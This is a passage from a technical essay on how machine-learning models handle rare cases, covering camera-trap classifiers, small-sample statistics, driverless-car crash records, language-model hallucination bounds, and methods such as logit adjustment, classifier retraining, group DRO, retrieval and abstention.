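| Weighted cross-entropy | 99.35 | 99.22 | 51.20 | 63.66 | 32.71 |
| LDAM | 99.40 | 99.22 | 52.55 | 63.75 | 35.71 |

Even with the standard loss, the model does well on rare species in its own test set, but it does worse on those in ENA. ENA shares nine species with the training data, all from the tail, and the best model classified barely half of the images of those species correctly.

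| Species in ENA | Images | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Coyote | 344 | 87.79% |
| American black bear | 475 | 77.05% |
| Virginia opossum | 725 | 65.79% |
| Bobcat | 333 | 61.26% |
| Red fox | 413 | 54.72% |
| Eastern gray squirrel | 312 | 45.51% |
| Striped skunk | 297 | 21.55% |
| Wild turkey | 427 | 0.00% |
| Horse | 63 | 0.00% |

Balanced accuracy over the nine species is 46.0%, lower than the overall 52.55% because the opossum, the most common species, is one of the easier ones. The model called 28 of the 63 horses cows and 19 red deer. It labelled 193 of the 427 turkeys "unidentified bird", which is more vague than wrong, but it called another 113 wild boar.

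The random split explains much of the gap between the two tests, because it puts near-identical frames from the same burst in both the training and test sets. If an animal triggered three pictures and one of them landed in the test set, the chance that at least one of the others landed in the training set is $1-0.2^2$, or 96%. Reporting accuracy by species does not fix this, because rare species also have near-identical frames in both sets. Horses and turkeys were among the weakest classes on the original test too, so the per-class figures were some guide to which species would do badly, but one could not have predicted from them that accuracy would fall to zero.

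The outside tests both removed the twins and changed the cameras, places and lighting, so they cannot show how much of the fall came from each. Many of the ENA horses appear at night or only in part, while the training photographs of horses are often blurred or obstructed, so the zero may partly reflect rare combinations of conditions. Splitting the original photographs by camera would have removed the twins while changing less of everything else. Medical researchers face the same leak when they split scans at random and images of one patient end up in both the training and test sets. According to *More slices, less truth*, studies that do this usually report accuracies above 95%, compared with 60 to 90% for studies that keep each patient's images together.

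When used with the scheduler, the three rebalancing losses raised accuracy by 1.5 to 4.3 points on ENA and by 0.9 to 1.7 points on Caltech. Both collections contain only tail species. The scheduler had a larger effect on ENA, where it added 10 points even with plain cross-entropy. Missouri contains many red deer and wild boar, which are both common in the training data. There, focal loss lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, weighted cross-entropy made little difference, and LDAM raised accuracy by 3.8 points. Adding the scheduler to LDAM reduced its accuracy on Missouri from 38.95% to 35.71%.

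Liu and Burghardt suggest that rebalancing makes the model somewhat worse at recognizing common species, and that this loss appears when the surroundings change. Their results only partly support this. The scheduler also lowered accuracy on Missouri with ordinary cross-entropy, and LDAM did better than cross-entropy with or without the scheduler. LDAM almost completely failed on wild boar, with an accuracy of 0.00% without the scheduler and 0.05% with it. Wild boar is a head class, so having many training images did not prevent this failure when the setting changed.

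### How much a few examples can prove

Six of the 48 kinds of animal have fewer than 20 photographs each, so holding out a tenth for testing gives at most about two test images per kind. A score on two images is nearly worthless, and even a perfect score on many more is weaker evidence than people tend to think.

Suppose a model makes no errors on $n$ independent examples. If its true error rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean run would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest error rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

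$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Thirty correct answers in a row are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%, and lowering that bound to 1% takes 300.

A model that gets nine out of ten cases right has a measured accuracy of 90%, but the usual exact 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 55.5% to 99.75%. A model with a true accuracy of 55.5% would get nine or more right about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true accuracy of 99.75% would make at least one mistake in ten cases about 2.5% of the time.

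These calculations are valid only for independent examples. Three hundred frames from ten bursts are closer to ten examples than to three hundred, so a perfect score might rule out only error rates above 30% or so. Collecting independent examples at random is also slow. Night-time cyclists made up 0.5% of the invented test set, so finding 300 of them would take about 60,000 random photographs. It is usually faster to go out at night and look for cyclists, as long as the developer doesn't treat the result as an average over ordinary traffic.

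When a model is tested on many small groups, its lowest score is partly due to chance. If a model is 90% accurate on each of 20 groups and the test has ten examples from each, there is a 77% chance that it will score 70% or less on at least one group. A developer should confirm a low score on new examples before trying to fix the problem. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends reporting results for each subgroup with confidence intervals, which would make such chance results easier to spot.

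### Crash records of driverless cars

Serious road accidents are so rare that these limits matter even after hundreds of millions of miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they are as safe as human drivers in the United States, where there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With no deaths, the 3/n rule gives $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

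A real fleet will have some fatal crashes, and it then needs far more miles to show how safe it is. At 95% confidence, the relative error in a rate measured from $x$ events is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20% therefore requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were really 20% safer than people, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so they require far fewer miles. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars are at least as safe as people, and detecting a 20% improvement would take 161 million.

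The largest public record comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. These rates imply three such crashes for Waymo, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over that distance, so the rate is uncertain by a factor of more than ten. Even the upper end is far below 58, so the comparison is convincing despite the small count. Waymo also reports 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected for human drivers, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65.

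In three cities, the cars had no crashes with serious injuries. The 3/n rule shows how differently one should read the three zeros.

| City | Million miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | Below 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | About 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | About 15% |

In Atlanta, the upper bound is $3/8.6 = 0.35$ crashes per million miles, well above the human rate of 0.22. The absence of crashes is encouraging, but a fleet somewhat worse than human drivers could also have had none.

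*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), supports the overall result. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The institute, a research body funded by US insurers, excluded incidents too minor for a person to report to the police. It found that the driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In Austin, where the institute had little data, the cars' crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

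*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), published in January, took the sceptical side. For serious injuries in the places where Waymo operates, the newer figures are strong evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. For deaths, the question is still open, since Waymo says it has too few miles to detect a difference. Its 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but 275 million is only the minimum needed for a fleet with no deaths, and it is based on a national death rate that includes motorways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

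In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) adds that every software update and every change in the surroundings may undermine the earlier evidence. Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions because smaller subsets would contain too few crashes to analyse. Another post in the discussion, also titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that mileage should add to the confidence engineers had before the cars went on the road, and that the conclusion depends heavily on that initial confidence.

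Crash rates also differ from a network's error rates. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes involving an injury or airbag deployment and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. A vision system can also make an error that doesn't lead to a crash, so a good crash record does not show that the system handles every kind of rare object correctly.

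### The chance of meeting something new

Waymo's cities get hardly any snow, so its record cannot show how the cars would cope with it. No test can measure a model's accuracy on something the test doesn't contain. But it is possible to estimate how often something new will turn up, using a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If $N$ observations include $N_1$ kinds of thing that occur exactly once, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly

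$$\frac{N_1}{N}$$

We can see why by removing each observation in turn and checking whether the rest contain another of the same kind. The removed observation counts as "new" if it was the only one of its kind, which happens $N_1$ times out of $N$. Formally, if kind $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected value of $N_1/N$ is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$, which is exactly the expected chance of meeting a new kind after $N-1$ observations.

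If a survey records 1,000 separate animal visits and 12 species appear only once ($N_1 = 12$), about 1.2% of further visits should be by species not yet on the list. The estimate does not identify those species or show whether the model would misclassify them. It also relies on the visits being independent. If a camera takes ten pictures of a rare animal during its only visit and the developer counts pictures instead of visits, that species has ten observations instead of one. Counting this way could reduce $N_1$ to almost zero and make the survey look complete when it was not.

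### Facts that a language model has seen once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the same estimate to put a lower limit on some of a language model's errors. Its example is birthdays. Nothing else about a person reveals the date, so a model that has never read it can only guess. The analysis assumes that each question has one right answer, which is chosen at random, independently of all other questions, and can be written in only one way. It also assumes that each training example gives either the right answer or "I don't know".

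Let $s$ be the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples $N$. With a probability of at least 99%, the share of the model's responses that are wrong is at least

$$s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The term $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration. It takes all the responses to which the model gives a probability above $1/m$ and compares how often they occur in the model's output and in the source of the training data.

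By the Good-Turing estimate, a share of about $s$ of the source's answers concerns people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model cannot avoid these questions by always replying "I don't know", because it has to give answers about as often as the source does. When it answers, it can only guess among 365 equally likely dates, so it is wrong 364 times out of 365. This lower limit on the error rate is nearly the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most about $s$ when $N$ is large.

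The facts that appear once in the training data only indicate how many others the data left out. The errors do not have to fall on the facts that appear once, which a model may memorize perfectly, as this method does. The share $s$ is measured over statements, not people. If 1,000 statements give the birthdays of 300 people, 200 of them once and 100 of them eight times, two thirds of the people appear once, but $s$ is 200/1,000, or 20%.

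Kalai and colleagues illustrate the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% wrong. The correction terms lower the guaranteed figure. With $s$ at 20% and perfect calibration, the formula gives 18% for 100 million training examples and about 8% for one million. For 10,000 examples the result is negative, so the formula guarantees no minimum error rate.

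Real text also departs from the assumptions. Many rare facts are not arbitrary, so a model can often do better than a blind guess. A surname, for example, may hint at a nationality. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of the argument, includes a result that allows for weak patterns, provided that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the rest. Errors in the training data can add to a model's mistakes, since it can repeat them as well as guess wrongly.

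Facts seen once are also hard to count. When five websites copy one obituary, the birthday in it no longer counts as a fact seen once, just as a burst of photos can make a rare animal look common. If a program treats two wordings of one fact as two facts, it may instead count a fact seen twice as two facts seen once. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up to the theory, bases the bound on the total probability of all statements missing from the training data, which the count of facts seen once only estimates. If users ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them, the true error rate may be much higher than the estimate from $s$.

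The bound's most important assumption in practice is calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A finished assistant can avoid the bound by declining to answer. A program that answers only from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated in this sense. The bound therefore does not show that hallucination is inevitable in the models people use.

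Most tests give no credit for declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed score each answer as simply right or wrong, so a model does best by guessing whenever it is unsure. They propose stating a confidence level $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know". At $t = 0.9$, a model loses nine points for a wrong answer, so answering raises its expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. Someone testing a model on obscure facts can get much of the same information by reporting wrong answers and refusals separately. Two models with 60% accuracy are very different if one declines the remaining questions and the other invents answers to them.

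## Reducing errors on rare cases

Ordinary training neglects rare classes because it minimises average loss, and common classes supply most of the average. Take a training set of 9,900 cows and 100 horses. A random batch of 100 images contains one horse on average, and over a third of batches contain none, so nearly every step moves the weights to suit cows. The network also learns how common each class is. By Bayes' rule,

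$$P(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

where $P(y)$, the prior, is the share of class $y$ in the data. If an image looks equally like a cow and a horse, the prior decides, and the network answers "cow". This gives the fewest errors overall if cows are just as common in use. It is a bad policy if missing a horse costs much more than a false alarm, or if horses are more common where the model will work.

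It makes sense to try the cheap remedies first, starting with those that leave the network's weights alone.

### Correcting the decision

Logit adjustment removes the class prior from a trained network's output. The developer divides each predicted probability by that class's share of the training data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 99% of the training images show cows and 1% show horses, and the network gives an image a 0.90 probability of being a cow and 0.10 of being a horse. The division gives $0.90/0.99 \approx 0.91$ for the cow and $0.10/0.01 = 10$ for the horse. After rescaling, the probability of a horse is $10/(10+0.91)$, or about 0.92.

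This is the probability that the animal would be a horse if the two classes were equally common. In a field where cows still outnumber horses 99 to 1, nine in ten such images show cows, and the corrected decision mislabels them as horses. The correction helps only if missing a horse is more than nine times as harmful as mistaking a cow for one.

A logit is the raw score $f_y(x)$ that a network gives a class before converting the scores to probabilities. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, write the corrected decision as

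$$\arg\max_y\,\big[f_y(x)-\tau\log\pi_y\big]$$

where $\pi_y$ is the class's share of the training data and $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. If the network's probabilities are accurate, $\tau=1$ gives the highest balanced accuracy that any rule can reach. But networks are often overconfident. If this one had given the cow 0.999 when 0.90 was justified, the correction with $\tau=1$ would raise the horse only to 0.09. With $\tau=2$, which divides by the squares of the shares, the horse gets 0.91.

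Menon and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10-LT, a version of CIFAR-10 cut down so that the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. The balanced error (100% minus balanced accuracy) fell from 27.2% to 22.6% with $\tau=1$, and to 19.1% with the best value of $\tau$. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species, it fell from 38.7% to 34.0%, and tuning $\tau$ hardly reduced it further. A developer should choose $\tau$ on validation data.

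The class counts in the training data may also differ from the prior that the network learned. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates that prior from the model's average predictions. Correcting for this estimated prior added 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points to the accuracy of models that already used another method for long-tailed data.

Logit adjustment assumes that each class looks the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that a handful of rare examples seldom represents the class well enough for this to hold. A fixed correction can also fail because the network's bias varies from image to image, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Logit Adjustment*, illustrate with a classifier that has seen many cats and few leopards:

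| Image | Score for cat | Score for leopard | Correction needed in favour of leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard, clear view | 56% | 44% | More than 0.24 |
| Leopard, distant and partly hidden | 70% | 30% | More than 0.85 |
| Cat | 67% | 33% | Less than 0.71 |

The last column gives the difference between the two logits. A fixed correction would have to be both above 0.85 and below 0.71, which is impossible, so it gets at least one image wrong. Wang and colleagues instead train a small model to re-rank the network's ten highest-scoring classes, using features such as the score gap between each pair. In a simulation with many such conflicts, it fixed 42% of the errors that re-ranking could fix, compared with 18% for the best fixed corrections. The benefit was small on standard image benchmarks and larger on several text tasks and on diagnosing rare diseases.

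### Retraining the final layer

The earlier layers of a classifier compute a list of features, and the final layer turns them into one score per class. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) investigated whether the earlier layers or the final layer caused poor accuracy on rare classes. They trained a network in the ordinary way on ImageNet-LT, which has 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 images each. They then froze the earlier layers, reset the final one and trained it for ten more epochs on batches in which every class was equally likely to appear. The test set is balanced, so overall accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

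| Training | Common classes (over 100 images) | Rare classes (under 20) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.9% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Balanced batches from the start | 61.8% | 15.5% | 45.1% |
| Ordinary, then whole network retrained on balanced batches | 55.4% | 24.5% | 46.3% |
| Ordinary, then only the final layer retrained | 61.5% | 27.0% | 49.5% |

Retraining only the final layer worked best, and ordinary batches produced better features than balanced ones. Balanced batches repeat the same few rare images, so the network can memorise them. The final layer has far fewer weights, so retraining it causes less memorisation.

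Kang and colleagues also found a method that needs no retraining. In their networks, common classes had larger weights in the final layer, so shrinking the larger weights had a similar effect. But Menon and colleagues showed that this pattern depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With Adam, a popular optimiser, the weights of common classes were no larger, and shrinking them did not correct the imbalance.

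### Changing the loss

A developer who can retrain the whole network can weight the loss on each example by the inverse of its class's frequency. This does little for a network that can fit all its training data, because a loss of zero stays zero whatever its weight. Very large loss weights can also make training unstable.

Balanced softmax builds the prior into the loss instead. In Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, the training probability of class $j$, which has $n_j$ examples, is

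$$\hat\phi_j=\frac{n_j\,e^{f_j(x)}}{\sum_i n_i\,e^{f_i(x)}}$$

During training, the counts $n_j$ give common classes their advantage, so the scores $f_j$ need to measure only how well the image fits each class. When using the trained network, the developer drops the counts and picks the class with the highest score. This method is equivalent to training with logit adjustment at $\tau=1$. On all four of Menon and colleagues' datasets, it did slightly better than correcting a finished network with $\tau=1$. Applying that correction to a network already trained this way would remove the prior twice.

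A similar problem arises if a developer combines balanced softmax with balanced batches. Ren and colleagues calculate that, near the end of training, the combination can weight a class by about $1/n_j^2$ instead of $1/n_j$. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports that adding balanced batches to logit adjustment on CIFAR-100-LT raised accuracy on rare classes from 26.1% to 31.4%. But accuracy on common classes fell from 62.4% to 48.7%, and overall accuracy fell from 47.2% to 45.0%.

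LDAM, one of the losses in the camera-trap study, works through margins. The margin of an example is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest of the others. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, demand a larger margin for rarer classes by subtracting a handicap $\Delta_y$ from the correct class's score during training:

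$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{e^{f_y-\Delta_y}}{e^{f_y-\Delta_y}+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{f_j}},\qquad \Delta_j=\frac{C}{n_j^{1/4}}$$

The constant $C$ is a setting to tune. A class with 16 examples gets a handicap five times as large as one with 10,000.

The fourth root comes from a bound on test error. For two classes with margins $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, the part of the bound that depends on the margins is proportional to

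$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\gamma_2\sqrt{n_2}}$$

Shifting the boundary between the classes increases one margin by exactly as much as it reduces the other, so the sum $\gamma_1+\gamma_2$ is fixed. Minimising the expression with this sum fixed makes each margin proportional to $1/n^{1/4}$. Cao and colleagues proved this for two classes and extended the formula to many by analogy. They also found that reweighting works better if it starts late in training, after the network has learned its features from unweighted data.

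Neither loss is always better. Menon and colleagues prove that the logit-adjusted loss targets the highest balanced accuracy, which LDAM does not do in general. Combining the two still cut the balanced error on iNaturalist from 33.6% to 31.6%, but raised it on ImageNet-LT from 48.9% to 51.3%.

### What simple retraining recovers after balanced softmax

In *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) found that retraining the final layer substantially improved the accuracy of networks already trained with balanced softmax, even though both methods correct for the prior. They froze everything except the final layer and retrained that layer on balanced batches with the same loss. The table shows accuracy before and after retraining. Places-LT is a long-tailed collection of scene photographs.

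| Dataset | Rare classes, ordinary training | Rare classes, before → after | Common classes, before → after | All, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT | 9.9% | 19.9% → 25.1% | 61.9% → 57.2% | 40.7% → 41.1% |
| ImageNet-LT | 22.4% | 38.2% → 45.1% | 63.6% → 54.5% | 51.0% → 49.4% |
| Places-LT | 6.6% | 18.6% → 28.4% | 36.8% → 26.2% | 27.6% → 28.4% |

On CIFAR-10-LT, accuracy on the rarest classes rose by 5.8 points, from 64.3% to 70.2%. Accuracy on rare classes improved in every run on every dataset. On the two large datasets, retraining took 7 to 9% as long as the original training, and the finished model runs no slower.

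But common classes lost accuracy every time, and on ImageNet-LT and Places-LT they lost more points than rare classes gained. Terven and colleagues used the combination that Ren and colleagues warn about, though only on the final layer. They did not try retraining with a different loss, so it is unclear how much of the drop on common classes is avoidable. Some of their starting networks were also weak. For CIFAR-100-LT, they list a published balanced softmax result of 50.8% accuracy overall and 33.4% on rare classes, obtained with other training settings. Their own networks scored well below this even after retraining. Better training of the whole network can therefore matter more than retraining the final layer, although retraining takes little enough compute to try on any classifier.

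### Optimising for the worst subgroup

Class frequencies are no help if the rare cases form a subgroup within a class, such as cyclists at night. If the developer has labelled the subgroups in the training data, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) can minimise the highest average loss of any group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

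Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $n_g$ for the number of training examples in group $g$, and $\ell$ for the loss on one example. In effect, training puts more weight on whichever group the model currently performs worst on. The model does not need group labels once it is in use.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested this on three tasks in which a cue usually goes with the label. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few blond people in the training data are men. In MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, words such as "never" usually go with contradiction. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group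 accuracy.

| Task and training | Ordinary loss | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual settings | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong weight decay | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| CelebA, usual settings | 94.8% / 41.1% | 94.7% / 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong weight decay | 95.8% / 37.8% | 93.5% / 86.7% |
| MultiNLI, usual settings | 82.5% / 65.7% | 82.0% / 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% / 66.0% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

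With the usual settings, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but hardly at all on the other two datasets. The networks fitted nearly all their training data, so every group's training loss was close to zero and group DRO had no worst group to improve. Strong weight decay or early stopping prevents a perfect fit, so reducing the loss on one group can increase it on another. Training with the ordinary loss then sacrifices accuracy on the rare group. On CelebA, stronger weight decay with this loss raised average accuracy by one point but lowered worst-group accuracy by three. Group DRO prevents much of the loss in rare-group accuracy, but lowers average accuracy by one to three points in most of these comparisons.

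The weight decay on Waterbirds was 10,000 times the usual value, so a developer who tries group DRO with standard settings may wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

### Adapting a large pretrained model

Many developers now start from a multimodal model already trained on web-scale data. In *TARS*, Park, Kim and Ro (2026) adapted one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to name species from small, imbalanced training sets. They fine-tuned it on labelled images, then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model gives eight answers for each image and training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. Common species still influence training more because they appear more often.

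TARS multiplies the learning signal for each species $c$ by a weight based on

$$t_c=\left(\frac{\bar n}{n_c}\cdot \mathrm{err}_c\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of training images of the species, $\bar n$ the average over all species, $\mathrm{err}_c$ the fine-tuned model's error rate on the species, and $\gamma$ a setting. Dividing $t_c$ by its median gives the weight, except that no weight is less than 1. A rare species that the model already recognises gets little extra emphasis.

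On photographs of squirrels and their relatives, the results were as follows:

| Training | Rare species | All |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 42.9% | 57.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 42.1% | 59.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then TARS | 48.4% | 62.7% |
| Fine-tuning on balanced batches | 54.8% | 65.7% |
| Fine-tuning on balanced batches, then TARS | 60.3% | 68.8% |

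TARS did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on rare species in all four main benchmarks. But on the squirrels, balanced batches alone improved results on rare species more than TARS did after ordinary fine-tuning. They are also simpler, so they are worth trying first. TARS also learns nothing from an image if all eight answers are wrong, because there is no right answer to reinforce. For the rare squirrels, about 59% of cases produced both right and wrong answers.

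### Whether the information is already there

All these methods use the same training examples in different ways. They are limited because developers have, as Cao and colleagues put it, "fundamentally less information about the minority classes". If all ten training photographs of speedboats show open sea, giving each a weight of 100 strengthens the network's association between sea and speedboats but adds no information about what a speedboat looks like on a trailer.

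Wan, Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026). They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100 and another on a long-tailed version, then mapped which parts of each image contributed most to the score of the correct class. The two networks' maps agreed closely for common classes but much less for rare ones, where the second network often relied on the background. Such maps are only indirect evidence of what a network uses.

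Kang and colleagues' results suggest that a network's features often already contain what it needs to recognise a rare class, and that only the final layer fails to use it. They raised accuracy on rare classes from 7.7% to 27.0% without new images or any change to the features. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) makes the same case for networks that rely on cues that only happen to correlate with the class. Large-scale pretraining strengthens the argument, because a model may have learned about trailers, boats and unusual viewpoints from other data. On Places-LT, Kang and colleagues started from a network pretrained on the full ImageNet, and retraining the final layer raised accuracy on rare scenes from 8.2% to 24.9%.

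Retraining narrowed the accuracy gap in ImageNet-LT, but rare classes were still 34 points behind common ones. The dataset's makers created the imbalance by removing images from a balanced collection, so there is little reason to think the rare classes were harder to begin with. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the missing images. Developers can check whether this is true of a particular rare class by retraining the final layer on balanced data and testing it on new examples. If accuracy stays low, more reweighting is unlikely to help, and the model probably needs more information about that class.

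### Collecting or generating examples

Collecting more examples of a rare case is the most direct way to add information about it, and the network can help find them. Suppose a company has a million unlabelled road photographs, of which 0.5% show cyclists at night. Labelling 10,000 at random would yield about 50 examples. If the company instead uses the network's features to find the 10,000 photographs most similar to known examples, and 30% of these show cyclists at night, labelling them would yield 3,000.

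The search is more likely to find cyclists who resemble those already found, so it helps to add some random photographs, and some on which the model's confidence is low or two models give different predictions. The new examples should come from many places and cameras, and the model should still be tested on a separate random sample.

Targeted collection changes the prior too. If a class makes up 10% of the new training set but 1% of cases in use, the network will predict it too often. The remedy is to multiply each probability by the class's share in use and divide by its share in training. A prediction of 0.50 for the class then becomes

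$$\frac{0.50\times 0.01/0.10}{0.50\times 0.01/0.10+0.50\times 0.99/0.90}\approx 0.08$$

Synthetic examples are cheaper than real ones, but they add information only if their source contains information that the training set lacks. Blending two photographs of horses produces another image much like them, but a graphics program can render a horse at night from any angle, and an image generator can use what it learned from its own training images. Either may also get details wrong, and the network will learn those mistakes, so developers should test the trained network on real photographs.

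Terven and colleagues made artificial feature vectors close to the boundary between a class and its strongest competitor. On CIFAR-100-LT, this lowered accuracy on rare classes from 25.1% to 20.7%. They suggest that a rare class's strongest competitor is usually a common class, so the artificial vectors fell in the common class's region of feature space. With randomly chosen competitors, accuracy was 26.1%, though in a single run.

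### Looking facts up

Reweighting pretrained features does not help with arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, because it cannot supply a date that was missing from a language model's training data. Retrieval can supply such facts by using a search program to find relevant passages in a collection of documents and add them to the prompt. The model can then take the answer from the prompt instead of relying on what it learned in training. Updating the documents also updates the answers without retraining.

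Each step of retrieval can fail. A system answers about 83% of questions correctly if its collection contains the answer to 95% of them, the search finds the answer in 90% of those cases, and the model then reads it correctly 97% of the time. Obscure people are hard for the search too, since it may return a page about someone else with the same name. Developers should measure the steps separately, because a better model cannot make up for a missing document.

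Image classifiers can use stored examples in a similar way. Kang and colleagues tested a classifier that averages the features of each class's training images and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. On Places-LT, it classified 27.3% of rare scenes correctly, compared with 8.2% for the original final layer. A developer can add a class to this kind of classifier by storing a few labelled images, if the features distinguish the new class from the others.

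### Declining to answer

Available data and documents will not cover every rare case. For the rest, the model can decline to answer or hand the case to a person. If a wrong answer is as bad as losing $c_e$ minutes of work and a referral takes $c_h$ minutes to review, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of error is below $c_h/c_e$. With $c_e = 100$ and $c_h = 5$, the model should refer every case with more than a 5% chance of error.

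This calculation needs the probabilities that apply where the model is used. In the example of the cow and the horse, the chance that the animal is a horse is still 0.10 if cows are 99 times as common, not the corrected figure of 0.92. But a 10% chance of a dangerous disease may be reason enough to call a doctor, even though "healthy" is the more probable answer. Referral can therefore catch rare cases without the false alarms that a forced choice would produce, as long as reviewers have time for the referred cases.

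Confidence is least reliable where the network has seen few examples, and a network that has learned to call horses cows may do so with 99% confidence. A developer should therefore check, for each subgroup, how many cases the model refers to a person and how many errors remain among those it answers. Suppose the invented road-user classifier refers its 200 least confident images out of 10,000. These include 60 of its 70 errors on ordinary images but only 3 of its 30 errors on night-time cyclists. Its accuracy on the images it answers would rise from 99.0% to about 99.6%, but it would still misclassify 27 of the 50 night-time cyclists. Referring every night-time image with a possible cyclist would catch more of these errors, if the system can recognise such images and a person can respond in time. In a moving car, a person may not have time to respond, and the safe response is to slow down.

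## Testing with harmless variations and repeated runs

An easy way to find unreliable answers is to change a detail of the input that should not matter, or to ask the same question again, and check whether the answer stays correct. These tests need little new labelling because the developer already knows the correct answer. For example, a photograph of a cyclist keeps the same label when it is darkened slightly.

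Suppose the developer prepares $K$ versions $x_1,\dots,x_K$ of each example, including the original, with correct answers $y_1,\dots,y_K$. The share of examples that the model gets right in every version is

$$P\,[\,f(x_k)=y_k \text{ for every } k\,]$$

The share of examples that a model gets right both in their original form and under every variation cannot exceed its accuracy on the originals. It also cannot be lower than the model's accuracy under attack, if the attacker is allowed to make all the same changes. The developer fixes the list of changes in advance, whereas an attacker searches for the one that does the most harm.

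Comparing the answers example by example is important because accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose the invented road-user classifier gets 470 of 500 photographs right, and again gets 470 right after someone darkens them. If 15 answers change from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, accuracy is 94% both times, but the classifier is right on both versions of only 455 photographs, or 91%.

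Some tests make a small change that *should* alter the answer. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of models that handle images and text, describes tests that swap the colours of two objects, move an object to the other side of a scene or edit the numbers in a chart. A model fails such a test if it keeps its old answer. The survey also says that benchmarks rarely vary the wording of prompts systematically, so it is hard to know whether a good score depends on one phrasing.

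### Noise, blur and unusual viewpoints

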